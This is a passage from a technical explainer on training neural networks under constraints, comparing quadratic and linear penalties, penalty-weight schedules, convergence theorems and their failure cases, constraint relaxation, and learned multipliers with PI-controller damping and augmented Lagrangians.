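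This is called **ill-conditioning**, meaning that the loss curves far more steeply in some directions than in others. Nocedal and Wright show that it is inherent to the quadratic penalty. Near the minimum, when there are fewer constraints than parameters, some curvatures grow in proportion to the penalty weight while the rest stay roughly constant. They warn that this alone makes many standard algorithms perform poorly.

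A quadratic penalty often needs such large weights because its gradient shrinks as the error approaches the limit. Consider an MNIST image with a reconstruction error of 0.015, which exceeds the limit by 0.005. With τ = 100, the linear penalty weights the gradient of that error by 100, while the quadratic penalty weights it by 100 × 0.005 = 0.5. To match the linear penalty, the quadratic penalty would need τ = 20,000, or τ = 100,000 if the error falls to 0.011. This explains why the constraints had almost no effect on a quadratic run that started at τ₀ = 100.

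It also explains a pattern that Lanzillotta and colleagues observed at large weights. The quadratic penalty left many images just over the limit, which is a poor result if the requirement counts every violation, however small. The linear penalty brought many more images within the limit.

The drawback of the linear penalty's constant push is a kink at the threshold, where the slope changes abruptly. In the running example with τ = 20 and a step size of 0.01, the slope just above 1 is about 18, so one step moves x back to about 0.82. Below the threshold, only the task loss acts, and it needs nine steps to bring x above 1 again, after which the cycle repeats. The penalty acts on one step in ten with a strength of 20, so its average strength is 2, which again equals the multiplier.

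x hovers around a point somewhat below the threshold and never settles at 1. With τ = 200 and the same step size, a single jump takes x to about −1. Smaller steps shrink the jumps, so it helps to lower the step size as τ rises. "Exact" describes the minimum of the penalised loss, but a run with a constant step size only gets near that minimum.

### Choosing the starting weight and the growth factor

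How large τ must become depends on the network's multipliers, which nobody knows in advance. Someone using a sequential method still has to guess, but at a schedule for τ instead of one correct weight. This guess is easier for the linear penalty, since any final τ above an unknown level will do.

Small changes in γ compound over training. In the MNIST runs with τ₀ = 100, multiplying τ by 1.005 each epoch raises it to about 350 by the last epoch, while multiplying it by 1.02 raises it to about 13,900. If τ grows too slowly, training ends before the penalty is strong enough. If it grows too fast, the parameters lag behind the changing problem, and steps large enough to make progress on the task become unstable. Lanzillotta and colleagues name a method less sensitive to τ₀ and γ as a goal for future work.

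Nocedal and Wright suggest multiplying the weight by a modest factor, such as 1.5, after a round that took a lot of computation, and by a larger one, such as 10, after a round that took little. They also advise raising the weight when the violation isn't falling fast enough. At 1% per epoch, the MNIST schedule takes about 41 epochs to raise the weight by a factor of 1.5, which is very slow by textbook standards. But a textbook round ends when the subproblem is nearly solved, and a network may be far from that point after a single epoch.

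Starting with too low a weight has a further risk in classical problems. Nocedal and Wright give the example of minimising −5x² + y² subject to x = 1, whose solution is x = 1, y = 0. With a quadratic penalty and a weight below 10, the penalised loss falls without limit as x grows, so the first round would diverge. The usual training losses for networks cannot fall below zero, so this kind of divergence cannot happen, but a run can still settle at an infeasible point, as on the cosine problem.

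Coelho, Costa and Ferrás (2024), in *A Two-Stage Training Method for Modeling Constrained Systems With Neural Networks*, avoid penalties altogether because they consider the weights troublesome to choose. They work with neural ODEs, networks that describe how a system changes over time. A linear penalty is a common way to impose physical laws on these networks. Their method first minimises only the average constraint violation, until the network is feasible. It then minimises only the task loss, rejecting any step whose violation exceeds a tolerance and returning to an earlier point.

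This removes τ, τ₀ and γ but adds a training stage and a feasibility check at every step. The check takes little compute for a few time series. With one constraint for each of 60,000 images, an exact check would mean a pass over the whole dataset before accepting a single step, which defeats the purpose of small batches.

### Updating the weight without rounds

When a round lasts one epoch and τ grows by 1%, each round is barely distinct from the next. A **single-loop** method removes the rounds entirely, taking one step on the current penalised loss instead of solving each subproblem. Any increase in the weight happens between steps.

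The running example can be solved with the quadratic penalty by setting τ to the step number and the step size to 1/(2 + τ). If x starts above the threshold, each step lands exactly on the minimum for the current τ, so x reaches 1.01 at step 198. With a neural network, one step does not solve the subproblem. But the example still shows the main design rule: the step size has to shrink as the penalty weight rises, so that the parameters can follow the minimum as it moves.

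Li, Cui and Wang (2026) designed *MoSSP* to avoid an inner loop. They explain that methods with an inner loop require someone to decide when each subproblem is solved well enough to move on, and tend to have many settings to tune. *MoSSP* takes one stochastic step per iteration on a smoothed version of the penalised loss, and steadies the noisy gradients with momentum, a running average of past gradients. In their analysis, they coordinate the penalty weight with the smoothing and the momentum. One intended use is training a network under an energy budget.

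*Exact Penalty Method for Variationally Coherent Stochastic Programming Problems* (2026) describes two strategies for choosing τ in exact penalties: assume a weight known to be large enough, or adjust the weight during the minimisation until it passes the necessary level. Existing rules for the second strategy did not suit the paper's problem. The appropriate kind of rule would have required solving an auxiliary quadratic problem, which is impractical with noisy gradients and millions of parameters. The method therefore bases its own update rule on the exact penalty function.

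The single-loop idea also extends to minimax problems, in which one set of variables minimises a function while another maximises it. *A Single-Loop Penalty-based Algorithm for Stochastic Minimax Optimization with Nonlinear Coupled Constraints* (2026) covers constraints that involve both sets. Its algorithm takes one ascent step and then one descent step, instead of solving the inner maximisation each time.

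A single loop does not need a rising weight, however. In *Stochastic Trust-Region Methods for Over-parameterized Models*, Yang and Wang (2026) fix the quadratic penalty's weight at 1/ε from the start, where ε is the target accuracy. On the running example, ε = 0.01 gives τ = 100 and a violation of 2/102, about 0.02, which is close to λ·ε. The user's chosen tolerance determines the weight, but the violation still depends on the unknown multiplier.

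Such a large initial weight makes the problem ill-conditioned from the first step. Yang and Wang counter this by including the constraint's curvature when calculating each step. They also compare each step's actual improvement with the predicted one, and shorten the next step if the prediction was poor.

*MoSSP* and the method of Yang and Wang both assume that noise affects only the task loss and that the algorithm can evaluate the constraints exactly at every step. This assumption suits a memory or energy budget, which depends on the parameters and not the data, but it doesn't suit the MNIST requirement, because evaluating all 60,000 constraints would take a full pass through the images. For sample-wise constraints, the epoch-by-epoch schedule of Lanzillotta and colleagues has the advantage of needing only those in the current batch.

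## What do the convergence theorems guarantee, and when do they fail?

A convergence proof for a sequential penalty method has to cover both the training steps within a round and the sequence of rounds as τ rises. Lanzillotta and colleagues prove a theorem about each for the quadratic penalty. Together, the theorems show that the rounds approach a feasible KKT point if the constraint gradients there satisfy a condition. This condition fails when a violated constraint has no gradient or when two requirements contradict each other.

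### How long a round takes

Let P be the penalised loss at the current weight τ, P₀ its value at the start of the round, and P* the lowest value it can approach. Stochastic gradient descent with one random example per step brings the expected size of the gradient down to a tolerance ε within

T = 2ρL(P₀ − P*)/ε²

steps. Strictly, this holds for a model picked at random from those the round has passed through, and not for the last one.

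The constant L limits how quickly the gradient of P can change between points. It is the sum of a fixed term from the task loss and a term from the constraints that is proportional to τ. In the running example, minimise (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, L is 2 + τ, the curvature of P where x > 1. The theorem uses a step size of 1/(ρL), so a larger τ means a smaller step size.

If τ rises tenfold, L can rise tenfold, and making the tolerance ε ten times tighter multiplies 1/ε² by 100. With everything else unchanged, the round then needs up to 1,000 times as many steps. Lanzillotta and colleagues point out that a slow schedule reduces this increase, because each round starts from the result of the last one and P₀ − P* is often small. In the running example, P₀ − P* is 0.66 when τ goes straight from 20 to 200, and about 0.000007 when it goes from 20 to 20.2. However, raising τ tenfold at 1% per round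 takes more than 230 rounds.

The constant ρ comes from the strong growth condition, which assumes that the squared gradient on a single example, averaged over the examples, is at most ρ times the squared gradient of the whole loss. So wherever the gradient of the whole loss is zero, the gradient on every example must also be zero. Networks with enough parameters to fit every training example can satisfy this condition for an ordinary loss.

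This assumption is more demanding for a penalised loss. Suppose two images share one parameter x and have the same task loss, (x − 2)², but the first requires x ≤ 1 and the second only x ≤ 2. With τ = 4, the average penalised loss has zero gradient at x = 1.5, but the first image's gradient there is 1 and the second's is −1, so no value of ρ is large enough to satisfy the assumption. The theorem allows the task and constraint gradients to cancel within each image, but not cases like this one, where gradients cancel only between images. One would expect such cases when a hard image and an easy one share parameters.

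Li and colleagues replace this assumption in *MoSSP*, their single-loop method, with the sole requirement that the gradient noise is bounded. They also count the steps for the whole run instead of for one round. To bring both the violation and the remaining gradient down to about ε, *MoSSP* needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ noisy gradients, or 1/ε³ with a more elaborate form of momentum and a stronger smoothness assumption. Making ε ten times smaller therefore takes about 10,000 or 1,000 times as many gradients. Both rates require a nearly feasible starting point and worsen to 1/ε⁵ and 1/ε⁴ without one.

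### Where the rounds lead

The second theorem of Lanzillotta and colleagues assumes that τ → ∞, that ε → 0, and that the parameters stay within a bounded region. Then, with probability one, the models from successive rounds have a limit point θ̄, meaning that infinitely many of them lie within any given distance of θ̄, however small. If the constraints that are at or above their thresholds at θ̄ have linearly independent gradients there, θ̄ is feasible and is a KKT point of the original problem.

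Linear independence means that

a₁∇g₁(θ̄) + … + aₘ∇gₘ(θ̄) = 0

is possible only when every number aᵢ is zero. In particular, none of the gradients can be zero.

The proof has three steps. The gradient of the penalised loss is ∇f + τ·Σ vᵢ∇gᵢ, where vᵢ = max(0, gᵢ − b) is the violation of constraint i.

1. **From expected gradients to actual ones.** By Markov's inequality, the probability that a round ends with a gradient larger than some level η is at most ε/η, which tends to zero. It follows that, with probability one, there is an infinite selection of rounds along which the actual gradient tends to zero. Since the parameters stay in a bounded region, some of these rounds converge to a point θ̄.
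2. **Feasibility.** Divide the gradient by τ. The task's share, ∇f/τ, vanishes as τ grows, which leaves Σ vᵢ∇gᵢ = 0 at θ̄. Independence then forces every violation vᵢ to be zero.
3. **Balance.** The products τ·vᵢ serve as estimates of the multipliers. If they grew without limit, dividing by their overall size would give another combination of constraint gradients equal to zero, which independence rules out. So they stay bounded and, along a further selection of rounds, settle at values λᵢ that are not negative and satisfy ∇f + Σ λᵢ∇gᵢ = 0. A constraint strictly below its threshold has no violation, so its multiplier is zero.

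The running example showed the third step at work when τ times the violation approached the multiplier, 2.

Because the first step selects only some of the rounds, the theorem guarantees one good limit point but does not rule out bad ones. For example, if round k went wrong with probability 1/k, independently of the others, the chance of a bad round would shrink to zero, but infinitely many bad rounds would still occur, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. Shrinking the tolerance ε fast enough prevents this. If ε halves every round, the probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma only finitely many rounds can go wrong at any given level η. But each round then takes up to four times as long as the one before, not counting the growth in L.

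The independence condition is less restrictive than it looks. The MNIST network has about 413,000 parameters, enough for 60,000 gradients to be independent. Two copies of the same image would break the condition because their gradients are identical, but this would do no harm, since violations are never negative and equal gradients therefore cannot cancel in the second step. Zero gradients and opposing gradients do cause problems. Lanzillotta and colleagues say that weaker conditions would also work and that they chose this one to keep the analysis simple.

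### From the theorems to a training run

Neither theorem guarantees a feasible model after a finite run, because the first concerns only how flat the penalised loss is and the second concerns only the limit. They also don't guarantee the best model or cover new inputs, which a later section discusses.

Lanzillotta and colleagues warn against taking for granted the assumption that the parameters stay bounded. Cross-entropy, the task loss in their MNIST runs, can keep falling as the parameters grow, because a classifier that is already right lowers its loss by becoming more certain. The loss may therefore have no minimum at finite parameter values. Weight decay, which these runs used, works against this growth but is not by itself proof of a bound. Without this assumption, the gradients in the second theorem still tend to zero in the same sense, but the parameters may have no limit point.

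Besides using a linear penalty and a fixed number of steps per round, the MNIST experiment departs from the theory by training a network with ReLU units. A ReLU outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise, so its gradient jumps at zero, while the theorems require task losses and constraints whose gradients change smoothly. Lanzillotta and colleagues cite a separate result in support of Adam and leave analysis of the linear penalty to future work. For now, the theorems are a reason to expect the general approach to work.

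### When a violated constraint has no gradient

On the cosine problem (minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5), the linear penalty could not move a run away from x = π/2, because the constraint's gradient is zero there. The quadratic penalty fails there for the same reason. The violation at x = π/2 is 0.5, the largest possible in this problem, and it stays at 0.5 however large τ grows.

This is compatible with the theorem. The second step of the proof shows that the violation times the constraint gradient is zero. Normally the violation must then be zero, but here the gradient is zero instead. Such a point is an **infeasible stationary point**, meaning that it breaks a constraint but no small move reduces the violation to first order.

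Li and colleagues explicitly address this possibility. Their feasibility result assumes that, at every step of the run, the combined pull of the violated constraints is at least some fixed multiple of the violation. Without that assumption, they guarantee only that the combined pull becomes small, which they call "infeasible stationarity". The point π/2 satisfies this weaker condition exactly.

Neural networks can have regions of parameter space where the gradient is zero. *Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning* (Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a case from a single ReLU unit with two parameters, w and b. All 1,000 examples have the input 1, so the output is always max(0, w + b). The target is 1 for 100 examples and 0 for the rest, and the task loss is the mean squared error. The constraint limits the mean squared error to 0.25 on a subgroup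 of 20 examples, 15 of which have the target 1.

Let x = w + b. The feasible values of x run from 0.5 to 1, and the best is 0.5, with a multiplier of 1.6. But if x is negative, the output is zero for every example and small changes to w or b don't change it, so the gradients of the task and the constraint are both zero on every batch. The subgroup error then stays at 0.75, three times the limit.

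Bosák and colleagues prove that three constrained methods never move from such a start: their own, which combines learned multipliers with a penalty that also acts near the threshold; an augmented Lagrangian method; and a method that switches between steps on the task and steps on the constraint. The proof covers any method that does not move when the task and constraint gradients are both zero, including sequential penalties with plain gradient descent. Multipliers or penalty weights can keep growing, but this has no effect because they multiply a gradient of zero. The starting point can be arbitrarily far from the feasible region.

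The example is weak evidence about constraints in particular, because ordinary training without any constraint gets stuck in the same place, with a task loss of 0.1 when 0.09 is possible at x = 0.1. A completely flat region is also much less likely in a large network, where some units are normally active on any given input. The example matters more for theory, because it shows that no general theorem can promise feasibility from every starting point, even for a network of one unit. It also falls outside a common assumption, weak convexity, which requires that a function become convex when a large enough quadratic is added. The kink at x = 0 bends downwards, so no quadratic can make the function convex.

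Bosák and colleagues prove a convergence result for their own method that covers networks with such kinks. The result shows convergence to stationary points of a modified problem but does not guarantee feasibility. They leave open which assumptions would cover ordinary networks and still guarantee a KKT point.

### Requirements that contradict each other

A run can also fail to become feasible because no feasible model exists. Suppose the running example has a second requirement, x ≥ 1.5, in addition to x ≤ 1. Between the two limits, the quadratic penalty gives the problem

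minimise (x − 2)² + (τ/2)·(x − 1)² + (τ/2)·(1.5 − x)².

The slope is zero at x = (4 + 2.5τ)/(2 + 2τ), which tends to 1.25 as τ grows. This limiting value is midway between the two bounds, so it violates each constraint by 0.25.

With the linear penalty, the total violation is 0.5 everywhere between x = 1 and x = 1.5, because any move within this range reduces one violation by as much as it increases the other. The minimum within the range therefore depends only on the task loss, which is lowest at the right-hand end. For every τ of 1 or more, the overall minimum is at exactly x = 1.5, where the model meets the second requirement and breaks the first by 0.5.

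| Weight τ | Quadratic penalty: x | Quadratic penalty: τ × violation of x ≤ 1 | Linear penalty: x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.286 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 1.254 | 50.7 | 1.5 |
| 2,000 | 1.250 | 501 | 1.5 |

With more constraints, the quadratic penalty acts like a mean and the linear penalty like a median. If three images require x ≤ 1 and one requires x ≥ 1.5, the quadratic penalty tends to 1.125, the mean of the four limits, and breaks all four constraints. The linear penalty with a large weight gives x = 1, which meets the first three constraints and breaks the fourth. That may be better if the fourth image has a wrong label, but it is worse if the image comes from a small group of patients whom the requirement was supposed to protect.

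Again the theorem gives no guarantee, because the two constraint gradients, 1 and −1, add up to zero and so are linearly dependent.

### Telling a contradiction from a stuck run

The penalised loss can converge as usual even when the constraints contradict each other, so the loss curve alone is not enough to detect the problem. The third column of the table, τ times the violation, is more useful. It levelled off at 2 in the feasible version of the example, but here it grows in proportion to τ because the violation stops shrinking. Similarly, Ramirez and colleagues observe that in Lagrangian methods, a multiplier that never stops growing often means that nothing can satisfy its constraint.

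Steady growth in τ times the violation often means that the requirements can't all be met, but it can also mean that the run is stuck. On the cosine problem, a run stuck at π/2 has a constant violation of 0.5, so the product grows with τ even though many feasible points exist.

A more direct test is to minimise the violations without the task loss, from several random starting points. The first stage of Coelho and colleagues' two-stage method works this way. If any run reaches zero violation, the requirements are compatible. If none does, that proves a contradiction only when the violations are convex functions of the parameters, as in the example with x. For a neural network, repeated failure is only evidence of a contradiction.

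This uncertainty affects the MNIST experiment too. In the runs that Lanzillotta and colleagues report, at most about 85% of the training images came within the limit. Higher weights or longer training might bring in the rest, or 20 numbers per image may be too few to redraw all 60,000 digits with an error below 0.01. If 20 numbers are too few, no feasible model exists, the independence condition must fail at every limit point, and the theorem guarantees nothing about feasibility for the problem used to test the method.

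Lanzillotta and colleagues trained the network on chest X-rays with minimum fidelities of 30, 40 and 50 decibels, and found that the method enforced the limit on all training images as long as it was not too high. A network that returned each X-ray unchanged would meet any such limit, but it would hide no message. So if the network can copy its input closely enough, the strictest limit is feasible, and the shortfall comes from training. The schedule raised τ by 10% every 10 epochs for 200 epochs, which is less than a sevenfold increase, so the final weight may have been too low.

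Sampling can also create a contradiction. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, note that even very good estimates of average constraints can make it harder to find a feasible model. For example, x = 1 satisfies both x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 1, but if the limits are estimated from data as 0.99 and 1.01 respectively, no x satisfies both.

### Relaxing a constraint on purpose

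When requirements turn out to be incompatible, someone has to loosen at least one of them. Hounie and colleagues propose doing so during training, by a stated rule. They treat each threshold b as a starting value and allow a relaxation u ≥ 0, so that the constraint becomes g ≤ b + u. The user chooses a cost h(u) for the relaxation, and training solves

minimise f(θ) + h(u) subject to g(θ) ≤ b + u.

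A larger u lowers the best achievable task loss but increases h(u). The two effects balance when a further small relaxation would increase h by as much as it would reduce the task loss. The multiplier λ measures this reduction per unit of relaxation, so the condition is h′(u) = λ. With several constraints, those that restrict the task most have the largest multipliers and, if h is the same for each constraint, receive the largest relaxations.

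With the quadratic cost h(u) = (β/2)·u², the condition gives u = λ/β. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) derives this formula for networks in which each layer must reduce the loss by a set fraction. In the original running example, the best task loss with the threshold at 1 + u is (1 − u)². This loss falls at a rate of 2(1 − u) as u increases, so λ = 2(1 − u). Setting βu = 2(1 − u) gives u = 2/(2 + β), or 0.091 for β = 20.

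That is exactly the violation that the quadratic penalty left at τ = 20. The two match because the smallest relaxation that makes a given model acceptable is the model's own violation, max(0, g − b), and substituting this into h turns the relaxed problem back into a violation penalty, with β in place of τ. So if a sequential quadratic method stops at a finite τ and has solved its last round, it has also solved a relaxed problem in which τ sets the penalty on violation. As β → ∞, the relaxed problem approaches the original constrained one. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which applies this kind of relaxation to fine-tuning language models, describes the same limit.

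The algorithm differs, however, because Hounie and colleagues keep u as a separate variable and adjust it during training together with λ and the network's parameters. Their updates use the estimated constraint value directly, without first taking the maximum with zero, so batch noise in an average constraint largely cancels over time. This avoids much of the bias that a violation penalty has when it estimates an average from small batches. The algorithm also keeps the multipliers finite when the constraints contradict each other. For the pair x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 1.5 with β = 20, the multipliers settle at 5.7 and 4.3, and the relaxations, which show how much each constraint was loosened, settle at 0.286 and 0.214.

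A linear cost, h(u) = γu, corresponds to the linear penalty and leaves most constraints unchanged. A constraint whose multiplier is below γ keeps its original threshold, because relaxing it would increase the cost by more than it improved the objective. Boero and colleagues reach the same kind of relaxation by capping the multipliers, and show that the cap amounts to loosening only the constraints where this is necessary. The idea is much older than deep learning. A hard-margin support vector machine requires every training example to lie on the correct side of a boundary by some margin, which is impossible if the classes overlap. The soft-margin version gives each example its own relaxation and penalizes it by γ per unit. Hounie and colleagues present it as a special case of their approach.

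This approach suits thresholds that were guesses. In an example from Hounie and colleagues, people know that an image classifier should have some insensitivity to rotation, but not how much. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) limits the error at each step of a forecast. A limit that is too strict may leave no acceptable model, so the paper uses the same kind of relaxation to find limits that a model can meet.

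It suits a firm requirement less well. With a quadratic cost, training relaxes every constraint that restricts the task, including those it could have met. In the original running example, x = 1 is feasible, yet β = 20 gives x = 1.091. The user must also choose β, which is no easier to interpret than a penalty weight, although the resulting relaxation is in the same units as the threshold.

The balance condition can also hold at relaxations that don't minimize the sum of task loss and relaxation cost. Hounie and colleagues prove that a balance exists if the best achievable task loss is a convex function of the relaxation, and that it is unique if the relaxation cost is strictly convex. On the cosine problem, however, the best achievable loss is concave. With β = 5, the condition holds at relaxations of about 0.19 and 0.39, where the sums are 0.81 and 0.84. Relaxing by 0.5, which abandons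 the constraint altogether, lowers the sum to 0.625.

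## What changes when the weights are learned instead of scheduled?

In a sequential penalty method, the penalty weight τ follows a schedule fixed before training. A Lagrangian method instead adjusts the weight during training, raising it while the model violates the constraint and lowering it while the model satisfies the constraint with room to spare. Ideally, the weight settles at the multiplier, whose value isn't known in advance.

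### Two alternating steps

The method works on the **Lagrangian**, which is the task loss plus the weighted distance from the threshold:

L(θ, λ) = f(θ) + λ·(g(θ) − b).

It starts from some λ, usually zero, and repeats two steps:

1. Take a gradient step on the parameters θ to lower L, leaving λ as it is.
2. Measure g and set λ ← max(0, λ + η·(g − b)).

The maximum keeps λ from going negative, which would make the loss reward violations. The multiplier's step size is η. With η = 0, λ stays at its starting value and, as Ramirez and colleagues point out, the method is ordinary training with a fixed-weight loss term. The threshold b has no effect on fixed-weight training, but when η is positive, λ can settle at a positive value only if g settles at b.

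The running example minimises (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, and its Lagrangian has its minimum at x = 2 − λ/2. If the first step finds that minimum exactly, the rounds go as follows for three values of η.

| Round | η = 1: λ | η = 1: x | η = 3: λ | η = 3: x | η = 4: λ | η = 4: x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0 | 2 |
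| 4 | 1.75 | 1.125 | 2.25 | 0.875 | 4 | 0 |

With η = 1, the distance to the solution halves in every round. With η = 3, it also halves, but x switches sides of the threshold each time. With η = 4, x never converges.

The second step takes very little time, because the first has already computed g. Ramirez and colleagues timed both kinds of training on the same hardware. Learning the multiplier added about 5% to a run of a few seconds and under 2% to a run of eight minutes.

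### Why the weight has to be able to fall

A schedule that only raises τ can overshoot the multiplier without changing the solution, because a linear violation penalty is zero once the model meets the limit. The Lagrangian term λ·(g − b) keeps decreasing as g falls below b, so too large a λ pushes x below 1 and sacrifices task performance unnecessarily. λ therefore has to end at the right value, and the update must be able to lower it when it is too large. Starting from λ = 3 with η = 1, the update lowers λ to 2.5 and then 2.25.

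With learned multipliers, each constraint gets its own weight. On the MNIST problem, each of the 60,000 multipliers changes only once per epoch, when its image appears in a batch. Lanzillotta and colleagues mention earlier work that trained networks under sample-wise constraints with augmented Lagrangian methods, but say it lacked a rigorous analysis of convergence with small batches.

### Twenty step sizes and twenty weights

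Anyone using the method still has to choose η. Ramirez and colleagues tested how much easier that is than choosing a fixed weight. Their data are 400 points in a plane, half from each of two classes, and a straight line separates the classes. The classifier's predicted probability for class 0 must average at least 70%. Without this requirement, a linear classifier is 99.75% accurate and the average is 50%. To reach 70%, it has to misclassify some points from the other class.

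They took 20 values between 0 and 100 and used each one first as a fixed weight c and then as the step size η. A selection of the results:

| Value | Fixed weight c: average probability | Fixed weight c: accuracy | Step size η: average probability | Step size η: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 49.96% | 99.75% | 59.56% | 96.25% |
| 0.01 | 49.98% | 99.75% | 69.96% | 84.25% |
| 1 | 54.24% | 99.50% | 70.00% | 84.25% |
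| 2.15 | 74.98% | 74.00% | 70.00% | 84.25% |
| 4.6 | 88.89% | 50.25% | 70.00% | 84.25% |
| 100 | 99.50% | 50.00% | 70.00% | 84.25% |

When used as step sizes, 15 of the 20 values brought the average to within a tenth of a percentage point of the target, all with an accuracy of 84.25%. The five smallest failed because λ grew too slowly to bring the average that close in 10,000 steps. None of the 20 values came within one point of the target when used as a fixed weight. The nearest, 2.15, overshot to 75% and lost another ten points of accuracy.

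Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer sweep may well find a working weight between 1 and 2.15. Nearly all their successful runs ended with λ = 1.83, which suggests searching near that value. So the experiment is evidence that a good η is easy to find, but not that a good c doesn't exist. The test was also an easy one, because the model has only three parameters and every step used all 400 points, so the multiplier responded to the exact value of the constraint.

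### Overshoot

The first table uses exact minimisation, which is not available for a neural network. Each change in λ usually follows a single gradient step instead, so the model lags behind the multiplier. Suppose x starts at 2 and λ at 0 in the running example, with a step size of 0.1 for x and η = 1. While x is above 1, λ keeps growing, and it passes the correct value of 2 at the third step. By the time x first meets the limit, at the seventh step, λ is about 3.5. λ then starts to decrease but is still far too high, so x falls to 0.67. After that, λ drops too low, and x exceeds the limit again from the seventeenth step, reaching 1.11.

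The multiplier λ is a running total of past distances from the limit, so it is large after a long stretch above the limit, and only a stretch below can bring it down. Whether a run ends with a feasible model therefore depends on when it stops. Elenter and colleagues trained a small network on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and required its predictions to change little when they altered a person's recorded gender or race. After the accuracy had settled, the model still broke at least one constraint in 85% of iterations.

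Overshoot also reduces accuracy. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, limited the density of each sparsified layer of a ResNet18 to 30%. With the plain update, the layers ended between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit, so training removed capacity that the limit allowed.

Gallego-Posada and colleagues had earlier proposed a simple remedy, the dual restart, which resets a multiplier to zero as soon as the model is strictly within the limit. In the layer-by-layer experiment, it removed the overshoot but left some layers up to 1.2 points too dense. It also depends on knowing for certain that the constraint holds. If the constraint only appears to hold because a batch is noisy, the reset erases a multiplier that is still necessary.

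### Damping the multiplier

Sohrabi and colleagues instead borrow the **PI controller** from engineering, where it regulates things like temperature. The letters stand for proportional and integral. The integral part is the running total that the plain update already keeps. The proportional part responds to the constraint's present value. Writing e for g − b at the current step and e′ for its value one step earlier, the update becomes

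λ ← max(0, λ + η·e + κ·(e − e′)).

When the violation is shrinking, e − e′ is negative and the new term slows the rise of λ. If the violation is shrinking fast enough, λ falls even though the model still breaks the constraint. When the violation is growing, the term makes λ rise faster.

With κ = 5, the run described above no longer swings. At the second step λ goes to 1.4 instead of 1.9, then rises slowly towards 2 without passing it. After 20 steps x has come down to about 1.05 without crossing the threshold. The drawback is that x approaches from the infeasible side, so a run that stops early ends slightly over the threshold.

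Momentum, the usual way to speed up gradient training, makes matters worse here. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that the standard forms of momentum are special cases of their update, and that positive momentum corresponds to a negative κ. It therefore raises λ faster when the violation is shrinking and more slowly when it is growing.

In the ResNet18 experiment, damping brought every layer to between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it, and raised test accuracy from 84.1% to 86.2%. The same value of κ worked for all the layers, but it still had to be chosen, and too large a value left the network over its limit. Sohrabi and colleagues suggest finding a good κ for this task by bisection. This brings back the repeated training runs that learned multipliers were supposed to make unnecessary, although a poor κ doesn't change the constrained problem being solved.

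Taking differences between successive measurements also amplifies noise. In a fairness experiment with ten constraints on a census dataset, the damped multipliers were unstable until Sohrabi and colleagues smoothed the measurements with a moving average. With smoothing, the damped update reached the same largest violation as the plain update, about 1.7%, compared with 20% for unconstrained training. It got there sooner and had a training accuracy of 92.4%, compared with 89% for the plain update.

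### The augmented Lagrangian

A much older cure for oscillation adds a quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian. When the model is over the threshold or close to it, the augmented Lagrangian is

f(θ) + λ·(g(θ) − b) + (τ/2)·(g(θ) − b)².

The constraint stops contributing any gradient once the constrained quantity g is more than λ/τ below its threshold b, where λ is the multiplier and τ is the penalty weight. After each round, the classical augmented Lagrangian method sets λ ← max(0, λ + τ·(g − b)), because τ times the violation estimates the multiplier. A pure penalty method discards that estimate and relies on a larger τ. The augmented Lagrangian method adds it to λ, so the next round starts with most of the gradient needed to enforce the constraint.

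On the running example with τ held at 20, exact minimisation gives x = 1 + (2 − λ)/22.

| Round | λ | x | τ that a pure quadratic penalty needs for the same x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.091 | 20 |
| 2 | 1.818 | 1.008 | 240 |
| 3 | 1.983 | 1.0008 | 2,660 |

Each round of the augmented Lagrangian divides the violation by 11. To match the violation after the third round, a pure penalty would need a τ of 2,660, which makes the loss's curvature in x about 120 times as large and requires correspondingly smaller steps. The augmented Lagrangian avoids this extra ill-conditioning.

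*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) connects the two methods through the total weight that each puts on the constraint's gradient. In the augmented Lagrangian, differentiating the two constraint terms gives a weight of λ + τ·(g − b), which is the running total plus τ times the present value. A PI controller uses the running total plus κ times the present value, so the gradients are the same if κ = τ and the starting values match.

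Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that for equality constraints, g = b, the two methods produce the same sequence of models with both Adam and plain gradient descent. For inequality constraints, g ≤ b, the sequences can differ because the methods apply the maximum with zero at different places. But under a standard regularity condition, both methods are stable at the same solutions, meaning that a run that starts close enough to such a solution will converge to it.

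The result explains why a larger κ suppresses oscillation, but it also shows that increasing κ adds the curvature of a quadratic penalty with that weight. In the small run above, κ = 20 would make a step size of 0.1 unstable. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien therefore suggest adjusting κ with the schedules that people already use for τ in augmented Lagrangian methods.

The equivalence requires one gradient step per multiplier update. If training takes several, only the first matches the augmented Lagrangian, and the rest minimise the plain Lagrangian with λ frozen. The equivalence also fails for optimisers that use curvature, because the two methods share gradients but not second derivatives. In both cases, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the augmented Lagrangian explicitly.

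### Where the plain Lagrangian has no minimum

On the cosine problem, learning λ is not enough by itself to reach the solution. The Lagrangian, like the fixed-weight loss, is concave in x for every λ, and training with the plain update either circles the solution or stops at an end of the interval.

The quadratic term can turn the maximum at the solution into a minimum. For b = 0.5, the solution is x = π/6, where the second derivative of the Lagrangian is −1.15. The penalty adds 0.75τ, so the total is positive if τ is above about 1.54. Ramirez and colleagues ran the damped update with κ = 12. After 1,000 steps, x had reached arcsin b and λ had reached the correct multiplier at every threshold they tested.

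All of these runs started at x = 0.5. A run that starts at x = π/2 would still stay there. Learned weights work where concavity makes every fixed weight fail, but they don't help a model that is stuck where the constraint has no gradient.

### The duality gap

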